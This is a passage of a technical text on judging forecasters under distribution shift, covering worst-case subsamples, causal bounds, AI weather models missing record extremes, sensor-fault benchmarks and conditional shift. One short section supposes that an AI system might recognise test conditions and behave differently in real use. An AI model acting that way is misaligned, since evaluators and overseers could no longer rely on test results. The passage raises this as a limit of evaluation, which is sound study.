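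An estimate can still be useful without a guarantee. Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating error, Average Thresholded Confidence, for classifiers that report their confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of evaluation cases below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of deployment cases below that threshold is then the predicted error rate. Across their image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But they acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. In the flu example, it would give the same estimate for the referrals and the epidemic, because it uses only the forecaster's outputs, which are the same in both cases.

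### Four deployments of the demand forecaster

The following deployments are outside the set of shifts assessed at s = 0.2, where the worst-case risk is 4.75. In the two deployments with more storms, ordinary days and holidays keep their relative proportions.

| Deployment | Largest density ratio | Risk | Covered at s = 0.2? | Covered at s = 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storms make up 50% of days | 10 | 5.66 | No | Yes |
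| A new kind of day makes up 10% of days, with a loss of 40 | Infinite | 5.58 | No | No |
| The loss on ordinary days rises from 1 to 6 | 1 | 5.75 | No | No |
| Storms make up 30% of days | 6 | 3.92 | No | Yes |

When storms occur on half of all days, storm days contribute 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the average loss. The other days have an average loss of 1.25/0.95, or about 1.32, and contribute 0.66, which brings the risk to 5.66. This exceeds 4.75 even though the forecaster does no worse on any kind of day than it did in the evaluation, because storms have become ten times as common and s = 0.2 allows at most a fivefold increase.

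A new kind of day causes a different problem, because reweighting cannot add days that the evaluation year did not contain. If that year had no heavy snow but a tenth of later days do, the familiar days contribute 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575 to the average loss and the snow days contribute 0.1 × 40 = 4. The evaluator could not have calculated the loss of 40 beforehand, because it depends on demand that nobody had observed.

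When the loss on ordinary days rises, the mix of days does not change. An operator who monitored only the frequency of storms and holidays would conclude that the deployment matched the evaluation, although the risk had more than tripled. The set excludes this case because it keeps the loss on each kind of day fixed. A reweighting might reproduce the change if the search also selected days by their outcome and the sample contained enough ordinary days with high losses.

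As with the certificate of robustness, a shift outside the assessed range need not be harmful. If storms occur on 30% of days, the largest density ratio is 6, above the limit of 5, but the risk is only 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1.32, or about 3.92. If the other days keep their usual proportions, storms would have to occur on about 40% of days before the risk passed 4.75.

At s = 0.05 the worst-case risk is 10, which is higher than the risk in all four deployments. This is guaranteed for the two with more storms, because the set now includes them, but it is a coincidence for the other two. Their risks could exceed 10 if the losses were larger. The risk would be 11.58 if the loss on snow days were 100 instead of 40, and 10.55 if the loss on ordinary days rose to 12 instead of 6.

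### Smaller fractions and larger sets

Making s smaller enlarges the set of deployments covered, but the worst-case figure soon stops rising. By Li and colleagues' tail-average formula, it approaches the highest conditional loss in the evaluation distribution as s approaches zero. For the demand forecaster, it is 10 at both s = 0.05 and s = 0.001, because no mix of the three kinds of day can have a higher average loss than storm days alone. More detailed selection variables can raise this limit, as when the loss is 18 on storm days with fallen power lines. But even if the search could select individual cases, the figure could not exceed the highest loss in the evaluation distribution.

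The evaluator could instead allow every distribution. The worst-case risk would then be a true upper limit for any deployment, but it would be useless for choosing a forecaster. With squared error, it would be infinite for every demand forecaster. With the Brier score, it would favor a forecaster that always gives a probability of 50%, which provides no information. That forecaster's loss is always 0.25, so its worst-case risk is also 0.25. Any other forecaster would have a higher worst-case risk. For example, a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.64 when the event does not occur.

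Some sets between these extremes can include new cases. A Wasserstein ball limits how far probability moves between cases, not how much each case's probability grows, so it can include a day slightly colder than any in the sample. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge this advantage over their own approach but note that the calculation is tractable only under restrictive conditions. The evaluator must also decide how to measure the distance between two days and how far the distribution may move. A deployment beyond that limit can still have a higher loss than the worst-case figure.

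### Generalized worst-case measures

One result of Li and colleagues might seem to contradict the argument. They generalize their measure and conclude that it can represent any worst case over distribution shifts. The generalization first replaces the single fraction with a weighted average of worst-case risks at many fractions,

∫ R_s dλ(s),

where λ sets the weight on each fraction. It then takes the highest such average over a whole class of weightings. An evaluator can use it to express concern about groups of several sizes at once.

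Li and colleagues connect these measures to coherent risk measures, which come from finance. A coherent risk measure turns a pattern of losses into one number and obeys four rules. If one pattern has losses at least as high as another in every case, its number is at least as high. Adding a constant to every loss adds the same constant to the number, and multiplying every loss by a positive factor multiplies the number by that factor. The number for a blend of two patterns is no higher than the same blend of their numbers. Under standard regularity conditions, each coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of distributions.

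For example, an evaluator might limit the average squared density ratio for the demand forecaster to 5. This set includes every distribution in the set at s = 0.2, along with some in which storms become more than five times as common. Its worst case has storms on about 46% of days and a risk of 5.79. The same figure is a weighted average of the worst-case risks at s = 1, 0.2 and 0.05:

0.258 × 1.75 + 0.396 × 4.75 + 0.346 × 10 = 5.79.

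However, the equivalence covers only distributions that the evaluation distribution dominates, meaning they give zero probability to any event that has zero probability there. If the evaluation distribution has no snow days, none of the distributions covered can have them. The measure also takes its conditional losses from the evaluation distribution, so it does not account for higher losses on ordinary days. The figure of 5.79 happens to exceed the risk in all four deployments in the table, but only the one with storms on 30% of days is among the distributions that the equivalence covers.

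Li and colleagues' theorem also requires that the evaluation distribution be divisible into ever smaller pieces, which they consider a mild condition. In addition, the risk measure must depend only on how often each loss occurs, not on which cases have it. A worst case in which storms may triple but holidays must stay at 15% of days fails the second condition, because a high loss on storm days counts differently from an equally high loss on holidays. So the theorem does not cover even every worst case over dominated distributions.

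### Causal assumptions and partial identification

Knowledge of how the data arise can extend a guarantee to shifts beyond reweighting of the existing data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses causal diagrams, which show which variables directly influence others. The analyst also marks the mechanisms that may differ in deployment. The method then finds the highest deployment loss under any causal model that fits the diagram and reproduces the existing data.

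This search is manageable when the variables have few values. If a yes-or-no outcome depends on one yes-or-no input, only four rules can connect them: always yes, always no, copy the input, or reverse it. Hidden causes affect the outcome only by determining which rule applies, so the analyst needs to consider the probabilities of only eight combinations of rule and input.

Jalaldoust and colleagues give an example in which a classifier relies on a signal that tracks a hidden cause of the outcome. The signal is reliable in both places that supplied data, and the classifier is wrong 1% and 4% of the time there. In the new place, the signal is no longer reliable and the classifier is wrong 49% of the time. A second classifier, which uses only the recorded direct causes, is wrong 20% of the time in all three places. An analyst who knew that the signal's mechanism could change would have reason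 to distrust the first classifier despite its low error, but that knowledge has to come from the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues accept that no guarantee is possible for any predictor if the places may differ in arbitrary ways.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how much such knowledge can achieve in a linear model. A quantity is partially identified if the data narrow it down to a range but not to a single value. In their model, data come from several environments, which could be regions or years. The inputs X and the outcome Y in environment e follow

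X = A_e + η, Y = β*ᵀX + ξ.

Only the shift A_e varies between environments. The true coefficients β* and the distribution of the noise terms η and ξ stay the same. The noise terms may be correlated, because a hidden factor can influence both the inputs and the outcome.

Suppose a demand forecaster uses temperature and the price of electricity, and the available regions differ in temperature but not in how prices are set. Comparing regions reveals the effect of temperature but not the effect of price, because economic activity could be raising price and demand together. A world where price strongly affects demand and one where it has no effect can produce the same data until something else, such as a tax, changes the price. This is the two-worlds construction again, but the model limits how far the worlds can differ.

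Kostin and colleagues take the highest risk over all the worlds consistent with the data and over all shifts up to a stated size. For a linear forecaster with coefficients β, the result is

γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² + γ(β_S − β)ᵀM(β_S − β) + R(β; P₀).

The last term is the forecaster's risk in an environment without a shift. The middle term is the cost of shifts in directions that the data include, such as temperature. Here γ is their strength, the matrix M describes their directions and relative sizes, and β_S is the part of β* that the data reveal. The first term is the cost of shifts in new directions, such as price. Their strength is γ′, and Rᵀβ contains the forecaster's coefficients in those directions. C_ker is the largest effect that the new directions could have, given an assumed limit C on the overall size of β*:

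C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²).

Suppose the revealed coefficient for temperature is 3 and the analyst assumes C = 5. The unknown coefficient for price can then be anything from −4 to 4. If the forecaster gives price a coefficient of 1, the worst possible true coefficient is −4. Each unit of shift in price then adds 5 to the error, so the first term is 25γ′. A forecaster that ignored price would have a first term of 16γ′. If using price lowers the risk by 2 when nothing shifts, it is worth using only if 9γ′ is less than 2, which means γ′ must be below about 0.22.

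The main result is about the lowest worst-case risk that any linear forecaster can achieve. If future shifts only go in directions already present in the data, this risk levels off as the shifts grow. If they include new directions, it grows in proportion to γ′ once γ′ is large enough, and the best forecaster then ignores the inputs in those directions. Without the limit C, the worst-case risk can be infinite. The data do not supply C, so the analyst must justify it some other way.

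Kostin and colleagues also compared training methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined unaltered cells with cells that had one of those three genes knocked out. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells had a different one of the three knocked out. With no new knockouts in the test data, the best methods were anchor regression, which guards against larger versions of the shifts in the training data, and a related method. With new knockouts, both did worse than ordinary linear regression. The predictor that minimizes the formula above did better than all of them, and Kostin and colleagues report that its lead grew with the share of new knockouts.

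This is good evidence that protection against familiar shifts may not carry over to new ones, and that accounting for unknown directions can help even when the data may not follow the linear model. But the gene experiment compares prediction errors, so it does not test whether the formula gives a valid upper limit on real data. Kostin and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it relies on a linear setting. Their model also excludes any shift that acts directly on the outcome or on the hidden factors. Home batteries change demand directly, so the formula would not cover the increase in loss from 1 to 6 on ordinary days.

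## Situations absent from the evaluation data

Some deployments involve cases that the evaluation data could not have contained. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues contrast emergency departments with intensive care. No reweighting of emergency visits will produce a patient in their second week on a ventilator.

Let ε be the share of deployment cases that have zero probability under the evaluation distribution. The risk in deployment is then

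R(f; Q) = (1 − ε) R(f; Q_old) + ε R(f; Q_new),

where Q_old is the distribution of the familiar cases and Q_new that of the new ones. The worst-case risk can limit R(f; Q_old), provided that the familiar cases stay within the set of assessed shifts. The only limit on R(f; Q_new) is the maximum of the loss, but if there is a maximum, a small ε is some protection. The flu forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.043. If 2% of its patients came from a group with no counterpart in the sample, and nothing else changed, its risk could be at most 0.98 × 0.043 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.062. The evaluator has to get the 2% from somewhere other than the sample. (A larger sample can supply events that were possible but happened not to occur, but it cannot supply events with zero probability.)

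### New values, new combinations and corrupted inputs

A case can lie outside the evaluation data in several ways. The simplest is a new value of one variable, such as a day of 41 °C when the hottest day in the evaluation data is 36 °C. Checking each variable's range would detect it.

A new combination of familiar values would pass that check. A hospital may treat many patients over 80 and prescribe a certain drug every day, but have a rule against giving the drug to anyone over 80. Its records then include patients over 80 and patients on the drug, but none who are both. If another hospital has no such rule, a forecaster used there will have to make predictions for a kind of patient that the first hospital's records could not include.

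An input can be corrupted or missing even when the situation itself is ordinary. Suppose a thermometer gets stuck at 18 °C in January. The weather and electricity demand are normal, but the forecaster receives a false reading. The evaluation data may include readings of 18 °C, but not in January or for four days in a row.

An evaluator can measure the loss under a corrupted input by taking an old case, falsifying the reading, running the forecaster again and comparing its output with the recorded outcome. For a new value or a new combination of values, the evaluator can still run the forecaster but cannot measure the loss, because nobody has observed the outcome.

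### A forecaster that never saw a strong storm

Evaluators can work around the missing outcomes by withholding known cases from a forecaster's training and then testing it on them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is an AI model that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each output back in extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979–2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

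Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. For one version of the model, Sun and colleagues removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 storms. Another version used the full data, and a control version lost a random quarter of the data but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting points.

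The researchers then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. They used 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, which produced 5,100 forecasts per version. The full and control versions tracked the storms' strengthening fairly well but tended to make the storms too weak. In the version trained without strong storms, strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, and the pressure barely fell below 980. When a storm was already past the cutoff at the start of a forecast, this version predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts began with a weakening and kept the pressure above 980 hPa for the full five days, and nothing in the output indicated an error.

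This version's training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two. The training data contained low pressures and tropical locations but not the two together, and training on storms elsewhere did not help the model forecast tropical cyclones.

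Training on similar storms elsewhere did help. Sun and colleagues also trained versions with strong storms removed from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific. Both did significantly better on Category 5 storms in that basin than the version trained without any strong storms, and the one without strong Western Pacific storms matched the full version on 3 of the 13 storms there. The study covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn similarly, but have not tested this.

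A forecaster's failure in a given situation stays hidden if the evaluation data contain no such cases. Sun and colleagues saw their forecaster fail on strong storms only because their test data contained the storms withheld from training. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the full version on global and tropical weather, weaker storms and storm paths. An evaluator whose records stopped at Category 2 would have had little reason to prefer either version, and a search for the worst-case subsample could not have included any stronger storms. Developers usually split one dataset into training and evaluation parts, so a situation missing from the dataset is missing from both, and the forecaster has to extrapolate in the cases that the evaluator cannot check.

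### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather allows a similar test without retraining. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a heat record whenever a temperature exceeded the highest ERA5 value for the same grid cell and calendar month in 1979–2017, and defined cold and wind records the same way. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

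Over all cases in 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models at almost every lead time, the interval between the forecast and the event. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the old record. The pattern was the same in the test year 2018. The AI models also tended to err on the same events, so agreement among them would not have been a reliable sign that a forecast was accurate.

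The errors were larger for these records, even though many of them were probably new only as combinations of place, season and temperature. A nearby grid cell, or the same cell in another month, may have been just as hot in the training years.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, object that this comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models are trained to minimize squared error, so each outputs an average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 20% chance of 41 °C and an 80% chance of 33 °C, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 34.6 °C. If the old record is 38 °C, that forecast misses a new record even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. HRES runs a single simulation, which sometimes produces 41 °C, so it looks better when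 the comparison includes only record-breaking days.

The objection to selecting cases by outcome is sound, but it may not fully explain why HRES did better. A well-fitted average should do well on days chosen because a forecast exceeds the record. Yet HRES still did better when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

Wessel and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. The AI models' Brier scores for predicting whether a heat record would be broken three days later were 21% and 24% better. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11–21% for WeatherGen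 and 9–17% for WeatherNext2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but its Brier score for records was still worse than those of the AI models.

This is the best evidence so far against the claim that AI models fail on records, but it compares them only with a physics-based model. A model can lose accuracy outside its training range and still outperform one that does worse, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. The study also covers just one year and one variable, and its ranking depends partly on which data the forecasts are checked against. For 2022, ERA5 has 622,799 heat records and the European Centre's operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models were clearly more accurate when checked against the operational analysis, the kind of data their developers had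 used to tune them. The results against ERA5 were mixed. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7–19% in Brier score for records at lead times of three to three and a half days.

The results for cyclones are less favorable. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, assigned a higher probability to the storm's true location than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could score. But FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, underestimated the strongest winds at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Sun and colleagues suggest a likely reason for the difference. Large-scale winds largely determine a storm's path,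 and those winds are not rare, so the AI models had many examples to learn from.

AI models can therefore extrapolate in some situations. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted the unprecedented 2024 rain in Dubai well, perhaps because the rain resembled past extremes in other regions. That explanation fits the partial success across ocean basins. The models remain weak at predicting intensities beyond anything comparable in the training data. An evaluator can rarely tell in advance which of these situations a new event will present.

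### Faulty and missing readings

Evaluators can create the missing cases when those cases involve corrupted inputs. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this for air pollution in Beijing, a wind turbine's output, an electricity transformer's readings, and freeway traffic. Each forecaster receives 96 hours of past readings and predicts the next 6 or 96 hours. The benchmark corrupts the past readings in eight ways and leaves the outcomes unchanged.

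| Scenario | Change to the readings | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Values move away from the truth | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | Variations shrink | A quarter of their true size |
| Noise | Random errors appear | 1 standard deviation |
| Spike | A single value jumps | 7.5 standard deviations |
| TimeStretch | Half of the window runs too slowly | Stretched by a factor of 5 |
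| TimeCompress | Half of the window runs too fast, then the last value repeats | Compressed to a tenth |
| StuckSensor | A sensor repeats one value | The whole window |
| MissingData | All readings drop out together | Half of the window |

In every scenario except MissingData, the fault affects only some of the continuous inputs, up to half of them at the strongest setting. The severity varies evenly between harmless and strongest, and the score for scenario p is the ratio of mean squared errors

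D_p = MSE_p / MSE_clean,

averaged over severities before taking the ratio. A score of 2 means that the fault doubles the error. The headline figure is the highest of the eight scores. It is a worst case too, but over a short list of named faults instead of all reweightings of the sample. Windmann and colleagues report it alongside the clean error and the error under the worst fault, because a ratio can flatter a bad forecaster.

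On the traffic data, a naive forecaster that repeats the previous day has a worst score of only 1.21, but its error is 1.270 on clean data and 1.537 under faults. PatchTST, a neural network, has the lowest clean error, at 0.453. Its error would have to more than triple to reach the naive forecaster's error under faults.

Among trained models, choosing by clean error often meant choosing the wrong one. PatchTST had the second-largest degradation on the traffic data, and another network, ModernTCN, had a lower error under its worst fault. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN and a simple linear model slightly beat a recurrent network (GRU) without faults, but the GRU had the lowest error under faults. Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecaster that needs no training on the target data, had the largest degradation on the transformer and traffic data. On the other two datasets, its clean forecasts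 were no better than repeating the last value.

Windmann and colleagues also tried seven ways to make forecasters more robust, and none helped in every case. Training on inputs altered to cause large errors reduced degradation for air pollution and the wind turbine, where noise and other false values did the most harm, but increased it for traffic, where missing and stuck readings were most harmful. Training on related faults reduced degradation for traffic but had no consistent effect for air pollution or the wind turbine. A method that rescales each window of readings lowered error on clean transformer and traffic data, so someone choosing by that error would have adopted it, but it increased average degradation on all four datasets.

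The benchmark covers one simulated fault at a time. Its strongest settings are standard values chosen to make datasets comparable rather than estimated from field data. It also does not indicate how often faults occur, which can matter more than the score. If a fault triples the demand forecaster's average loss on 5% of days, the risk rises from 1.75 to about 1.93. If the same fault affects half of days, the risk rises to 3.5. Windmann and colleagues therefore present the benchmark as a way to screen forecasters, and ask that forecasters also be checked against recorded faults from the system in question.

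Some robustness tests don't use outcomes. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) defines a probabilistic forecaster as robust at a given input if any change smaller than η in that input moves the forecast for each future time by less than ε. It measures the movement by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another. If one forecast is certain of 10 and another gives even odds of 10 and 14, the distance is 2. A forecaster that ignored its inputs would pass this test, so the test is useful only for forecasters that are already accurate on inputs without errors.

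### Moving cases at a cost

Optimal transport, like the Wasserstein balls mentioned earlier, applies this notion of distance to the evaluation data. Moving a case to a new value carries a penalty that grows with the distance. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines such moves with reweighting. Like the certificate of robustness, its measure is the smallest change in the data that would produce a given level of loss, r.

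With n cases, the evaluator moves each input xᵢ to a new value xᵢ′, gives the case a weight wᵢ, and looks for the lowest possible value of

(1/n) Σ [θ₁ wᵢ ‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖² + θ₂ φ(wᵢ)],

subject to (1/n) Σ wᵢ = 1 and (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ′), yᵢ) ≥ r.

This form applies when each case moves to a single place. The θ₁ term penalizes moving cases, and the θ₂ term penalizes reweighting them. The function φ is zero at a weight of 1 and grows as the weight departs from 1. One choice that Blanchet and colleagues consider is φ(w) = (w − 1)². An infinite θ₁ rules out moves, so cases can only be reweighted, and an infinite θ₂ rules out reweighting. A higher minimum total penalty means a more stable forecaster.

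For example, a forecaster might predict winter demand from temperature alone, lowering its forecast by 2 units for every extra degree. On calm days, which make up half of the sample, the forecast is 1 unit too low, so the loss is 1. On windy days, the other half, it is 3 units too low, so the loss is 9. The average loss is 5, and the evaluator wants to find the smallest change that would raise it to 7.

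Reweighting alone has to raise the share of windy days from 50% to 75%, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, at a cost of 0.25θ₂. Moving the temperature readings alone can produce the same loss if they are 0.09 degrees too high on calm days and 0.27 on windy days, at a cost of about 0.042θ₁. The readings move further on windy days because extra error adds more to the loss where the error is already large. If θ₁ and θ₂ are equal, the lowest-cost change combines the two methods. Windy days rise to about 54% of the total, the readings move by 0.07 and 0.22 degrees, and the cost falls to about 0.035 times the common value of θ₁ and θ₂.

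These numbers depend on how the evaluator measures distance. In degrees Fahrenheit, the same moves would count for 3.24 times as much. With several inputs, the evaluator must also decide how many degrees of temperature equal one unit of humidity or price, and the data do not determine that ratio.

Squaring the distance favors many small errors over a few large ones, but real sensors often make a few large ones. A thermometer stuck at 18 °C when the true temperature is −5 °C is wrong by 23 degrees, which gives a weighted squared distance of 529θ₁ for that day. The average of 0.042θ₁ that raised the average loss from 5 to 7 would allow one such day in about 12,600. A forecaster could therefore look stable under small input errors and still fail badly when a thermometer breaks.

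The method also needs a loss at each new point. Blanchet and colleagues set an infinite cost on any change to the outcome, so every case keeps its recorded outcome however its inputs change. This is reasonable when a thermometer is faulty, since the fault has no effect on demand, but wrong when the day really is warmer, because people would use less heating. In this form, transport covers corrupted inputs much better than new weather. An evaluator could make this cost finite, but the losses at new points would then reflect the chosen cost rather than how demand responds to unobserved temperatures.

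### Generated stress tests

Another approach is to generate whole new series. Traditional stress tests rely on people to think of adverse scenarios, but Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *Mast*, train a classifier to find them. It uses features of a time series to predict the probability that a forecaster will have unusually large errors, high uncertainty, or "hubris", their term for large errors combined with low uncertainty. They add oversampled or synthetic series to the classifier's training data and report that this improved its predictions in experiments on six datasets with 97,829 series in total.

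A classifier like this can find weaknesses that nobody thought to look for, and hubris deserves particular attention because the user gets no warning. But the classifier learns from the forecaster's past errors, so it also has to extrapolate when a series is unlike any of those cases. When an evaluator measures loss on synthetic series, the generator produces the outcomes as well as the inputs, so the loss measures how far the forecasts differ from the generator's outcomes. If the forecaster and the generator learned from the same history, they may have the same gaps.

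A generator can supply the missing events only if it can produce realistic events beyond its own data. In 2025, Sun and colleagues wrote that generative AI models had not yet demonstrated this ability for extreme weather, and preferred physics-based models as a source of synthetic storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports partial success. Its rainfall generator, StormGen, was trained without the most extreme storms in the record. For each withheld storm, StormGen received the initial rainfall and a setting for extreme storms, and produced 32 versions. Many went beyond the range of the training data, toward the longest and most intense of the withheld storms. This does not show that StormGen could have forecast those storms, because the setting in effect steered it toward extreme ones. But a stress test only needs realistic storms,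 and evaluators should ask for this kind of check against withheld storms before trusting a generator.

### A variable that never changes

The hardest case is a variable with the same value in every evaluation record. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probability that an AI system will carry out a harmful request, and all the records come from tests of that system. If the search selects only by whether a test was under way, every case has the same conditional loss, and the worst-case risk equals the ordinary average at every fraction s. Adding this variable to other selection variables doesn't change the worst-case risk either. Optimal transport could switch the value from "test" to "real use", but with outcomes fixed, the evaluator would be assuming that the system behaves the same way in real use, which is uncertain. Generated records have a similar weakness, because a simulation of real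 use is still a test, and the system may be able to tell. To learn about the forecaster's loss in real use, the evaluator needs either outcomes from real use or a good reason, from outside the records, to believe that the system behaves the same way in tests and real use.

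## Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes

A forecaster can also fail on inputs that the evaluation sample covers well. Suppose that many patients in a hospital's records share one input profile (the same age group, vital signs and test results) and that 10% of them develop an infection. The forecaster correctly gives every patient with this profile a 0.1 probability of infection. Its average Brier score for the profile is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

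A search that selects by inputs alone can make this profile more or less common, but it can't change the 0.09. It takes infected and uninfected patients in the proportions found in the records, so the calculation assumes that patients with these inputs will go on developing infections at a rate of 10%. If the rate in deployment is r, the loss is

0.81r + 0.01(1 − r) = 0.01 + 0.8r.

At a rate of 30% the loss is 0.25, almost three times the evaluation figure, although the patients look the same on every recorded input.

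### Causes of conditional shift

A new treatment or a difference in policy can change how inputs relate to outcomes. If a hospital starts giving preventive antibiotics, fewer patients with the same readings on admission will develop an infection. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which households receive food stamps. US states have different eligibility rules, so households with the same recorded attributes can receive food stamps in one state but not in another.

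Sometimes the definition of an outcome changes while its name stays the same. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) includes 15 prediction tasks, one of which is to predict whether a child's blood lead level exceeds a reference value from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If the agency lowered that value, some children would become positive cases even though their blood lead levels had not changed.

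Changes in how staff record the outcome have a similar effect, and they can make a forecaster look better. If staff in the hospital example started missing half of the infections, the recorded rate would fall to 5% and the measured Brier score would improve from 0.09 to 0.05, although patients would be just as ill as before. Any of these changes can happen suddenly or build up over years.

### Unrecorded variables

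A conditional shift can also appear when nothing has changed except the population. Let U be a variable that the records leave out. The probability of the outcome for given inputs is then an average over the values of U:

P(Y | X) = Σᵤ P(Y | X, U = u) P(U = u | X).

If the mix of U changes, the left side changes too, even if every P(Y | X, U = u) stays the same.

Suppose that 20% of patients with the profile above are frail, and that 30% of frail patients and 5% of the others develop an infection. The overall rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. At another hospital, 60% of patients with the same recorded inputs are frail, so the rate is 20% and the forecaster's loss is 0.17. If frailty is not recorded, the larger share of frail patients looks like a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

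The evaluator could cover this shift by recording frailty and adding it to the selection variables, even if the forecaster never uses it. The loss is 0.25 on frail patients and 0.05 on the others. Frail patients are three times as common at the second hospital, and at s = 1/3 the worst-case subsample for this profile is 60% frail, with a loss of 0.17. The loss could not exceed 0.25, however common frailty became, as long as the infection rate in each group stayed the same.

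Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, demonstrate the effect with census data. They trained a model on people in West Virginia to predict who had a job, without education as an input. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. When they added education and trained a new model, again only on West Virginia data, it was right for 70% of people in Maryland. Because the researchers left education out on purpose, the example shows that one missing variable can cause a sizeable drop in accuracy, but not how often this happens in practice.

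An unrecorded variable is particularly troublesome when it influences both the inputs and the outcome. Reddy and colleagues explain that a change in its distribution can then alter the frequency of the inputs, the frequency of the outcomes and the relation between them at once. In their simulation, the outcome rose with the input within each environment, but the environments also differed in the unrecorded variable. A linear regression fitted to the pooled data predicted lower outcomes for higher inputs. Three training methods designed for distribution shift gave similar results.

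Reddy and colleagues improved predictions for new environments by adding a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden one. An evaluator could also use proxies as selection variables. For example, a record of who uses a walking frame doesn't measure frailty exactly, but it would let the search separate some of the frail patients from the rest. To choose this proxy, the evaluator would have to suspect that frailty matters.

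### Selecting by the outcome as well

The best reply is to let the search select by the outcome as well as the inputs. The evaluator then doesn't have to know what might cause a conditional shift. For a yes-or-no outcome, a change in frailty, treatment or record-keeping can affect the loss for a given profile only by changing the event rate, so a search that can raise or lower this rate covers all such changes up to some size.

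To isolate the conditional shift, suppose the evaluator keeps the distribution of inputs fixed by taking the same share s of every input profile. For the profile with a 10% infection rate, the search selects infected patients first because their loss is 0.81. It adds uninfected patients, whose loss is 0.01, only if there are too few infected patients to make up the share.

| Fraction s | Highest event rate | Worst-case loss for the profile |
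|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.41 |
| 0.125 | 80% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.81 |

At s = 0.2, infected patients can make up at most 50% of the subsample. This covers the second hospital, where the event rate is 20%, but not a deployment in which 80% of patients with these inputs develop an infection and the loss is 0.65. Letting the distribution of inputs vary too would not include that deployment. If the profile is as common as before, infected patients with the profile are eight times as common, and s = 0.2 allows at most a fivefold increase.

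If no patient with a given profile developed an infection in the evaluation data, no subsample can contain such a case. Suppose the forecaster gives these patients a 0.01 probability of infection. Their average loss is then 0.0001 in subsamples of any size. If a new strain of bacteria later infects 20% of them, their average loss rises to about 0.20.

### The cost of selecting by outcome

The most cautious choice of selection variables lets the search use both the inputs and the outcome. The conditional loss of a case is then just its own loss, since f(X) and Y determine that loss. The search therefore picks out the cases where the forecaster was wrong, including those where it was wrong only by bad luck. In the example, the forecaster's worst-case loss at s = 0.1 is 0.81, even though its 10% forecast was exactly right.

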